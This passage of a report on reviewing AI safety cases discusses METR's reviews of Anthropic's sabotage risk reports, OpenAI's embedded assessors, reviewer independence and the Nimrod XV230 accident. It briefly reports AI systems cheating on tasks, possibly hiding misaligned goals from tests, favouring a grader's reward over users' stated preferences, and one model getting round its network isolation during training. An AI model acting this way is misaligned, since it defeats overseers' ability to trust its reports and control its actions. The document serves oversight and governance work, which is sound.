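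Reviewers can seldom repeat every test, so they should choose those whose results would change the conclusion and those where the producer had the most freedom, for example in setting the pass mark. The steps listed in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* don't include rerunning any tests, although DeepMind had made them public. The review team therefore graded what the tests can show and took the reported scores as given. A reviewer with access to the model could also vary the prompts and tools, and read transcripts of the failures, since a failure to operate a tool is little evidence about the model's situational awareness.

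### Writing the counter-argument

A decision-maker who receives 20 separate defeaters may not be able to tell whether together they amount to a serious objection. The DeepMind team therefore combined them into three "counter-cases". A counter-case is an argument only that the producer has not established its conclusion, whereas a risk case is an argument that the system is too dangerous.

The reviewers' first objection concerned the tests. They noted that makers of safety-critical systems typically have to show failure probabilities of around 10^-9, and that no known method can show this by testing a system only from the outside. This is a serious objection to relying on tests, but it applies equally to every frontier model, so it does not help a decision-maker tell safer models from more dangerous ones.

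The second concerned human oversight. Unlike the employees DeepMind had compared AI agents with, thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at once and produce more work than anyone can read. People also grow tired of alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right.

The reviewers' third point was that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the company. If staff keep updating a model after its evaluation, for instance, the results may no longer describe the version in use. This point is the most useful to a developer because the developer can act on it. DeepMind could answer it by showing how it controls changes, without any advance in the science of testing.

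### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had much more access when reviewing risk reports from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In these reports, the company argues that a certain kind of risk is low, so they resemble safety cases rather than risk cases, despite their name.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also grades every disagreement by how much it affects the risk report's main conclusion. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue adds real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the conclusion. A critical issue would probably overturn it.

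That review covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that led to catastrophe. METR saw the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests and internal evidence on the model's capabilities. METR also listed the assumptions its own conclusion would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or explain each one.

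One set of assumptions concerned training pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Working from a public document, the DeepMind team found many faults in its definitions and logic, but could not have found a factual error like this one.

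METR's access was limited too. It interviewed only one employee to check Anthropic's answers and could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Anthropic dealt with many of the issues raised in an earlier draft of the review, and the final version listed three significant issues instead of six and nine minor ones instead of 17.

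#### Claude Opus 4.6

METR was more hesitant about the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the risk from the model was very low but not negligible. But it was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because models may recognise that a test is artificial. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

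METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about the risk, but whoever approved the release could not have used it. A reviewer who reports after the decision should separate what the decision-maker could have known from what came later.

Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could, although five had at first answered differently. In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. By May, METR had learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, according to its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

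A worse problem was that the lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the danger 40% likely and someone who thought it 1% likely would give the same answer. METR also pointed out that ruling out full automation did not rule out the risk, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still set its direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it. METR based its agreement on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. It prepared an original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) advises readers to use the original, which addresses the report as METR first received it.

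#### The reviews of late 2026

Reviews of different sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report varied widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report.

METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees for its work on automated research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also used its access to correct Anthropic's account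 in a direction unfavourable to the company. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers who don't want to rely on Anthropic's word have to trust METR's judgment instead.

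### What a review can conclude

A reviewer's finding about a whole case can take one of four forms.

| Outcome | What it means | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The argument holds, the evidence is sufficient, and the reviewer has stated the remaining doubts | METR on Opus 4 and 4.1 |
| Supported within a narrower scope | The conclusion holds only for certain versions, users, safeguards or periods | METR agreed about Opus 4.6 but only "mostly" about later models that Anthropic wanted to include |
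| Returned | The reviewer cannot judge yet because definitions, analysis or data are missing | The DeepMind case, had the team been working closely with the company |
| Not supported | The argument and evidence do not establish the conclusion | METR on Anthropic's evidence about automated research |

The reviewers of DeepMind's case came close to describing a return, though they did not use these labels. Their initial reading showed that the case was incomplete. They say that if they had been able to contact DeepMind quickly, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing risk analysis and system description before continuing. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing information the company might already have had.

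A reviewer can reach a verdict of "not supported" without believing that the system is dangerous. METR thought Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through automated research, but still found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. After such a verdict, if the reviewer knows of better evidence, the producer can add it to the case and resubmit. If nobody has better evidence, the decision-maker is being asked to rely on a guess, even if it is a good one.

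A reviewer who accepts a narrower scope has to state its limits in terms staff can enforce. A scope of "safe for internal use" would repeat the DeepMind problem. A list of the teams, tools and permissions covered would let someone notice when use had gone beyond what the reviewer accepted.

### Signs of a superficial review

A review can be short without being superficial. Jurkovic and colleagues state at the top what they read and what they didn't have, so nobody need mistake their review for a deep investigation. The warning signs are in how the reviewer worked:

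- **The reviewer adopted the producer's terms.** Someone who accepts "severe harm" without a definition has no way to test the claim.
- **The reviewer considered only the producer's threats.** A clean result may then mean that both parties overlooked the same thing.
- **Every comment is about presentation.** Clearer wording is welcome, but a reviewer who has tested the argument can usually name the claim most likely to fail.
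- **The reviewer accepted summaries of results.** METR had the questions from Anthropic's survey, which is how it found that the lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50%.
- **Issues disappear without explanation.** A producer may have supplied new evidence, changed the system or only softened a sentence. After Anthropic revised its Opus 4.6 report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues and printed each of them in an appendix, where readers can judge the reasons.
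- **The reviewer agrees with the conclusion and says nothing about the argument.** Anyone may believe that a model is safe for reasons that appear nowhere in the case.
- **Nobody can say what would change the verdict.** Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent when no person understands them. A reviewer can probe for this by altering one assumption, such as giving the model internet access, and asking the producer's staff which claims would fail.

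## Who reviews, and how independent they are

A careful method achieves little if the reviewer has a reason to go easy on the producer or never sees the unsafe part of the system. A decision-maker therefore needs to know who wrote the review and on what terms. Knowing that the reviewer is described as "independent" isn't enough, because people use the word for almost anyone who works for a different organisation from the producer.

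### What independence consists of

Independence has at least six components, and a reviewer can have some without the others.

- **Selection.** A developer that picks its own reviewer can avoid anyone known for saying no. It may also want a veto over individual members of the review team. It has a fair reason for this, since those people will see trade secrets, but it could use the veto against whoever asks the most awkward questions.
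- **Payment.** The hope of another contract can influence a reviewer more than the fee for this one. The pressure is worse in frontier AI, where a reviewer who upsets one developer has only a handful of other possible clients.
- **Questions.** A reviewer can answer a narrow question honestly while the main risk lies outside it. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. An assessor who keeps to such a list has let the producer draw the boundaries.
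- **Access.** A reviewer who sees only the transcripts, staff and models that the developer offers can report truthfully on all of them and still mislead the reader.
- **Publication.** If the developer can remove evidence from a report, outsiders may see the conclusion without the grounds for it. Some delay is reasonable when a finding describes a security hole that nobody has fixed yet, and OpenAI's principles ask for time to do so.
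- **Assumptions.** People who trained in the same places and read the same papers tend to worry about the same threats. Miles Brundage, who heads the auditing institute AVERI, used to lead OpenAI's policy research. He knows how a developer works, which is valuable, but he may also have absorbed some of its habits of thought.

Control over the questions can also favour the reviewer. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes privately administered tests and quotes three Google DeepMind researchers, who say that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". A developer that can't see the questions can't train its model on the answers. The researchers expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies.

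How reviewers are chosen and paid mostly affects whether they will report a flaw, while the questions they are asked, the access they have and the assumptions they bring affect whether they find it. A contract can address most of these factors, but it can't ensure that a reviewer thinks differently from whoever wrote the safety case.

### What a second reviewer adds

Shared assumptions matter because companies and regulators often respond to doubts about a review by commissioning another one. An invented example shows how much a second review can help.

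Suppose 1,000 safety cases arrive and 30% are flawed. A reviewer catches 70% of the flawed cases and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones. The reviewer therefore passes 90 of the 300 flawed cases and 630 of the 700 sound ones, so 12.5% of the passed cases are flawed (90 / 720).

Now a second reviewer with the same skill examines the 720 cases the first one passed. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second passes 27 of the 90 flawed cases (30%) and 567 of the 630 sound ones (90%). The flawed share falls to 27 / 594, or about 4.5%. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same errors as the first, all 720 cases pass again and the flawed share stays at 12.5%.

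For *n* reviews with independent errors, the general formula is

flawed share = *f*(1 − *c*)^*n* / [*f*(1 − *c*)^*n* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)^*n*]

where *f* is the fraction of cases that are flawed at the start, *c* is the fraction of flawed cases that each reviewer catches, and *r* is the fraction of sound cases that each reviewer wrongly rejects. Most real pairs of reviewers will fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap.

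| Reviews | Flawed cases passed | Sound cases passed | Flawed share of passed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| Two, with independent errors | 27 | 567 | 4.5% |
| Two, where the second copies the first's verdict half the time | about 59 | about 599 | 8.9% |
| Two, with all errors shared | 90 | 630 | 12.5% |
| Two, who miss the same flaws but wrongly reject different sound cases | 90 | 567 | 13.7% |

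The last row is slightly worse than a single review. The second reviewer rejects 63 sound cases and no flawed ones, so the developer pays for extra work and the share of accepted cases that are flawed rises. This could easily happen with reviewers who have never met. If 70% of flaws are easy to see and current testing methods can't detect the other 30%, every competent reviewer will catch the same 70%.

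Reviewers who work for different employers may therefore still make the same errors. A decision-maker could estimate how much their errors overlap by planting known mistakes in a practice case and having both reviewers assess it separately.

A better-informed reviewer can also do as much good as an additional one. If a single reviewer caught 90% of flawed cases instead of 70%, the flawed share after one pass would be 30 / 660, again about 4.5%. Embedded assessment gives up some independence in exchange for access, which can be worthwhile if the access helps the reviewer find more flawed cases.

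### Five kinds of reviewer

Companies often organise their internal checks using the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published in 2020 to update its older "three lines of defence". The first line is the staff who build and run the product and manage its risks. The second line is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge those staff. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are working and reports to the board rather than management.

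At an AI developer, the safety case team would belong to the first line and the internal review team to the second. Internal audit, the third line, might check how often the review team had sent a case back and what happened to the reviewers who did so. It would not reassess every model. Because all three lines work for the developer, outside reviewers add a check that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill towards its own critics.

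| Reviewer | Independence | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low: same employer, and often the same assumptions | High, especially on this particular system | The widest of the five, if management cooperates |
| Board or ethics committee | Depends on its legal duties and on who appoints the members | Usually broad, with little technical depth | A board can demand anything but mostly sees what management prepares |
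| Commissioned firm | Separate employer, but the developer selects and pays it | Strong on method, with the system still to learn | Whatever the contract allows |
| Embedded assessor | Separate employer, working on the developer's premises and terms | Strong in a chosen specialism | Deeper than outside testing, but negotiated |
| Government institute | Own budget, though ministers can influence its priorities | Growing, in competition with companies for the same people | Voluntary unless the law requires it |

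The internal team's main advantage is knowledge. Buhl and colleagues point out that expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in the companies that build it. Developers also get information earlier, and some of what they know is tacit and hard to convey even when they are legally required to share it. An insider already knows, for example, that a certain test breaks whenever engineers change the prompt format, which an outsider may need weeks to learn. But the insider may have stopped thinking of it as a problem.

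A board committee can ask for any document and stop a release, so its independence depends largely on what duties its members have and to whom. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI when it restructured. The group considers the most important to be a requirement that directors consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. This duty formally removes a conflict of interest, but it doesn't help a director notice that a stealth test measured the wrong thing, so the committee also needs somebody else's review. Management can more easily ignore an ethics committee with only advisory powers, though a member from outside the field may ask basic questions that the specialists have stopped asking.

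When a developer commissions a firm as reviewer, much depends on what it asks the firm to do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations or provide more evidence for them, and also as protection against blind spots. Checking claims and finding blind spots are different jobs, because the blind spots are usually in what the developer's argument leaves out.

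Government institutes don't need the developer's fees and may know more about likely attackers than a company does. But OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and UK AISI as voluntary agreements. A voluntary agreement gives an institute a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, because the institute could lose its access.

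None of the five is strong in every column, so a developer gains most by pairing reviewers with different weaknesses. For example, an internal team and a government institute are less likely to overlook the same things than two internal teams that work closely together.

### Nimrod XV230

In the best-documented failure of safety case review, three organisations, including one with the title of independent adviser, approved a case that left a hazard unresolved, and that hazard later proved fatal.

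The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. Nimrod XV230 was the first to enter service, in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it refuelled in mid-air, then caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The accident was the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982.

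Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister who later became a judge, published his official review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, in October 2009. He concluded that the most likely cause of the aircraft's loss was that fuel overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay beside one of the tanks and ignited on a hot-air duct. The danger had built up over 20 years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The pipes ran at around 400 degrees. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew couldn't reach it.

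Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in 2001 and continued until 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases, so it was looking for flaws in its predecessors' work. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third phase and was also the customer and the body that accepted the result. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

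BAE Systems finished its phases with 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards, including the hot-duct fire risk (Hazard H73), were in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that the company had rushed the work and cut corners. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. Many of those hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work.

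The project team could have discovered this by reading the reports carefully, but it did not. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without proper supervision. It also failed to follow its own safety management plan and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. After signing off BAE Systems' work, the team had another chance to discover the problem when it had to classify the outstanding risks itself, but it classed Hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

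QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave called its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant".

In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

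In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech given eight years after the review, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the safety case had cost several hundred thousand pounds and was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, knew most about how the aircraft flew and what state it was in, but none of them had helped to draw up the case, and very few knew that it existed.

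#### Why the extra reviewer did not help

Formally, the Nimrod had more independent review than most AI models have had. QinetiQ was a separate company with relevant expertise, and Haddon-Cave criticised it for being careless and compliant, not for having a financial stake in the answer. But it had no agreed question to answer and did no examination of its own. QinetiQ and the project team both relied on BAE Systems' word, so the three sign-offs amounted to roughly one review, by the party with the most to hide.

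The three organisations also all assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. With that shared assumption, they could make the same errors without anyone being corrupt. The part of the ministry that looked after equipment was also trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and a finding that the fleet needed major work would have been very unwelcome.

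A more independent adviser might not have needed much skill to notice the danger, because the hazard list had the word "Open" beside a possible catastrophic fire. One hazard in a long list is easier to pick out in hindsight, but that doesn't excuse a failure to read the list. Haddon-Cave concluded that proper skill, care and attention would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

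The railways had the same problem. In his speech, Haddon-Cave recalled the public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where Major Holden, a former railway inspector, testified that audits "tended to chase paper trails". The auditors checked whether the railway was following its accepted safety case, but seldom asked whether the case was any good. A process audit of the Nimrod safety case would likewise have found a completed document with the required signatures.

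According to a December 2009 statement, the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including a new and independent Military Airworthiness Authority. Haddon-Cave also wanted front-line maintainers and operators to have a major role in writing and maintaining future safety cases. Reviewers also need to talk to ordinary staff, who are the people most likely to know if the official account is wrong.

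### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Staff access became one of the main points of dispute when OpenAI let outside assessors into the company in late 2026. Support for letting assessors in had grown after the Hugging Face incident in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders usually tested a model's final version shortly before release, whereas the behaviour behind that incident arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from use inside the company or from weak monitoring and procedures, which nobody can test by sending prompts to a finished model.

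Wide access is much less useful if the reviewer doesn't have time to use it. OpenAI had already let three researchers investigate the incident on site. They had two days at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was overconfident.

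In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are more specific. OpenAI said they also supported its commitments under that autumn's White House accord.

| Assessor | What it examines | Form of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight in training, testing or internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
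| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests in post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training | Six weeks from early December, with a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
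| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, in order to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Embedded researchers use Goodfire's own software and publish findings as they go |

Goodfire's role differs from a reviewer's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi thinks it looks like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but a decision-maker shouldn't count it as an independent check on the safety case.

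#### The terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the pilot's conditions. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded member of staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw written reasoning. They can also read selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and safety case documentation. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

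Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The committee receives the full version.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. If Apollo Research is right that some of the gravest risks arise during internal use, the public will not see Transluce's results for the models it has most reason to worry about. The board committee will have the findings, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether it acted on them.

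Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI chooses which employees the assessors may interview. If someone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo cannot publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

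OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential material, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. The explanation lets readers see that something is missing. They would find it much harder to notice that an interview never took place because an employee decided not to ask permission.

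Apollo has also worked jointly with OpenAI, so the two may share assumptions about what scheming looks like. Some of their joint findings were unfavourable to OpenAI, however. One study found that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over the stated preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership.

#### The objection

Critics say that this is far less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in the WXPR report that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Interviews matter, she said, because employees "help you find your blind spots". None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, which would show what staff tell one another privately.

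OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR had outlined a broad survey of misalignment, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. It had also asked to analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example. Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main function.

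Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar complaints. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was now quietly abandoning. Another, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and wondered why they had to, given Altman's public promise. OpenAI had reportedly fired the three over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Zvi suggests that the firings, whether or not they were justified, may make remaining staff more cautious about talking to assessors.

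These critics have interests too. The three researchers are in dispute with a former employer, and the publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright, as the magazine discloses. But their main factual point doesn't depend on their word alone, because Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

#### OpenAI's reply

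OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a way to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims.

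The security argument is partly valid, since a full employee account would expose trade secrets and Slack contains many private conversations unrelated to safety. But even without standards, a developer could offer supervised searches of messages about a particular incident, or let staff contact an assessor in confidence. OpenAI would lose some control by making those changes, but would reveal very little confidential information.

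The critics are right that the agreements don't fulfil the pledge. The assessments may still be worth having, and even Zvi welcomes them as a first step with credible partners. If all six of Apollo's people work full time, they will put in about 24 person-months, six times as much as the outside team put into DeepMind's safety case. They will also have internal evidence that the outside team never had. OpenAI can reasonably use the results to test the claims that the assessors examine, but not as approval of a whole safety case.

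### Anthropic's pledge

Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's pledge to bring in independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. In its November report on OpenAI's programme, WXPR says only that Anthropic had said it would set up its own, and gives no start date or terms.

By then, METR had received substantial access to Anthropic's data and staff for its review of automated research, but only for that topic. An evaluator with an employee's access could follow an unexpected finding from one part of the company into another without first negotiating a new agreement. If Anthropic keeps control over redactions, as it did in METR's assessment that October, such an evaluator might learn a great deal that the public never sees.

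## How the decision is made

The reviewer judges the argument, and the decision-maker chooses whether to act on it and answers for the result. Suppose a reviewer agrees that a model carries a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a disaster. The decision-maker still has to choose whether to accept that risk, based also on what people gain from the model, who would be harmed and what would be lost by waiting.

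A decision-maker can therefore refuse a well-supported case, for example because the product offers too little benefit to justify even a small risk. They may also have grounds to approve a product after an unfavourable review. Suppose a new version of a model fixes a dangerous flaw in the one customers already use, but the reviewer finds the new version's case incomplete. Refusing the new version would leave the flawed one in use, so the decision-maker could reasonably approve it if they record why they overruled the reviewer and can defend those reasons later.

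### The options

The decision-maker has five options:

- **Approve.** The activity goes ahead as the case describes it, and the decision-maker accepts the remaining risk.
- **Approve with conditions.** The activity goes ahead only while certain things stay true. A good condition also tells staff what to do when they are unsure. Help Net Security describes one at OpenAI: if a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.
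- **Narrow the scope.** The decision-maker allows part of what the producer asked for. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research workloads in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then opened a more restricted route for running code and assessed workloads individually before letting them resume.
- **Return.** The producer has to supply missing evidence or analysis first. OpenAI in effect did this to itself in August 2026, when it held back its largest reinforcement learning run.
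- **Refuse.** The risk is too high, or nobody can realistically produce the evidence that would show otherwise.

Conditional approval is the easiest option to misuse, because a company in a hurry can turn an unsolved problem into a condition with a deadline after the launch. The Nimrod safety case was full of recommendations for further work that nobody had done. To guard against this, decision-makers can ask whether they would still approve if they knew the further work would go badly, and require the work before approval if they wouldn't.

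Conditions on an approval also depend on someone being able to withdraw it quickly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The company had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days that autumn, after a model in training got round its network isolation. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall published weights, so conditions set after publication have little force.

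### What the record should contain

A written record lets other people check the decision and makes it harder for the decision-maker to change their reasons afterwards. It should contain:

- **The decision:** the exact model version and use, the option chosen, the date and the name of the person who answers for it.
- **The basis:** what the decision-maker read, whom they questioned and which parts they took on trust.
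- **The review:** the reviewer's verdict in the reviewer's own words.
- **Unresolved defeaters:** each open doubt, how much harm could follow if it proves right, why the decision-maker can tolerate it, and who must resolve it by when.
- **Departures from advice:** every finding the decision-maker overruled or set aside, with the reasons and any evidence the reviewer lacked.
- **The accepted risk:** an estimate that allows for errors in the argument as well as the risk calculated in the case.
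- **Interests:** bonuses, shares, launch dates or contracts that could have influenced the decision.
- **Limits:** the conditions on the approval and the events that would end it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already requires some of this. It commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Listing those conditions is valuable because staff can check them after release without reopening the whole argument.

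The entry on departures from advice matters most when something goes wrong. If a reviewer warned that a monitor missed one attack in five and the chief executive released the model anyway, an investigator needs to know whether the chief executive had better data, thought the attacks were harmless, or never read the warning.

### Doubt about the argument itself

The entry on accepted risk needs a calculation that safety cases often omit. In an invented example, a case claims that the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 10^-7. The decision-maker thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, perhaps because of a false assumption or a mistake in a model. In that event they would put the risk at 10^-3. The overall risk is then:

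overall risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(unsound) × risk if unsound

= 0.99 × 10^-7 + 0.01 × 10^-3

≈ 0.0000001 + 0.00001

≈ 10^-5

This is about a hundred times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out this reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They applied it to assurances that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would not cause a disaster. They warned that an argument's probability estimate becomes suspect when the chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger than the estimate.

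The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for.

| Change to the example | Overall yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01 × 10^-5 |
| More evidence cuts the claimed risk from 10^-7 to 10^-9 | 1.00 × 10^-5 |
| Better review cuts the chance of an unsound argument from 1% to 0.1% | 1.10 × 10^-6 |
| A separate safeguard cuts the risk if the argument is unsound from 10^-3 to 10^-5 | 1.99 × 10^-7 |

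Improving the claimed figure a hundredfold makes almost no difference. The separate safeguard helps most in this example, but only if it would still work when the main argument fails. If the main argument relies on the assumption that a model can't recognise tests, for instance, a safeguard that relies on the same assumption would fail too.

To bring the overall risk near 10^-7 by raising confidence alone, the decision-maker would need to believe that the chance of the argument being unsound is about one in 10,000 or less. Few people could justify that for a new kind of argument about a new kind of system. A team might be only 77% sure of its conclusion because the conclusion rests on five claims, each held with 95% confidence. If the risk without the argument is again 10^-3, the overall risk is then about 2.3 × 10^-4, or one in 4,400 a year.

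One objection is that both added numbers are guesses. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, so the decision-maker shouldn't assume disaster whenever the argument fails. For "risk if unsound", they should use the risk they would assign to the system without the argument. This reasoning doesn't justify blocking every system, even though nobody can be certain that an argument is sound. It gives the decision-maker a more realistic figure to weigh against the benefits, and they should apply the same doubt to the alternatives, including keeping an older system.

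A decision-maker should read a claimed risk of 10^-7 as conditional on the argument being right. When that figure is much smaller than any plausible chance that the argument is mistaken, they learn more by asking how the argument could fail than by asking for a more precise figure.

### Showing that the decision-maker understands

People need to understand an argument to judge how likely it is to fail. In August 2026 Barrett and colleagues proposed that decision-makers should have to show their understanding before they act. They argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-written documents have made it weaker evidence.

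Their method has two main documents. Experts on the system write the **Understanding Basis**, which extends the safety case. In it they show that the argument is consistent, rests on evidence and fits with knowledge from outside the project. They also identify "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are untrue but help people understand. A diagram that shows human oversight as a single box might be one. They must show that each simplification is close enough to the truth for the decision being made.

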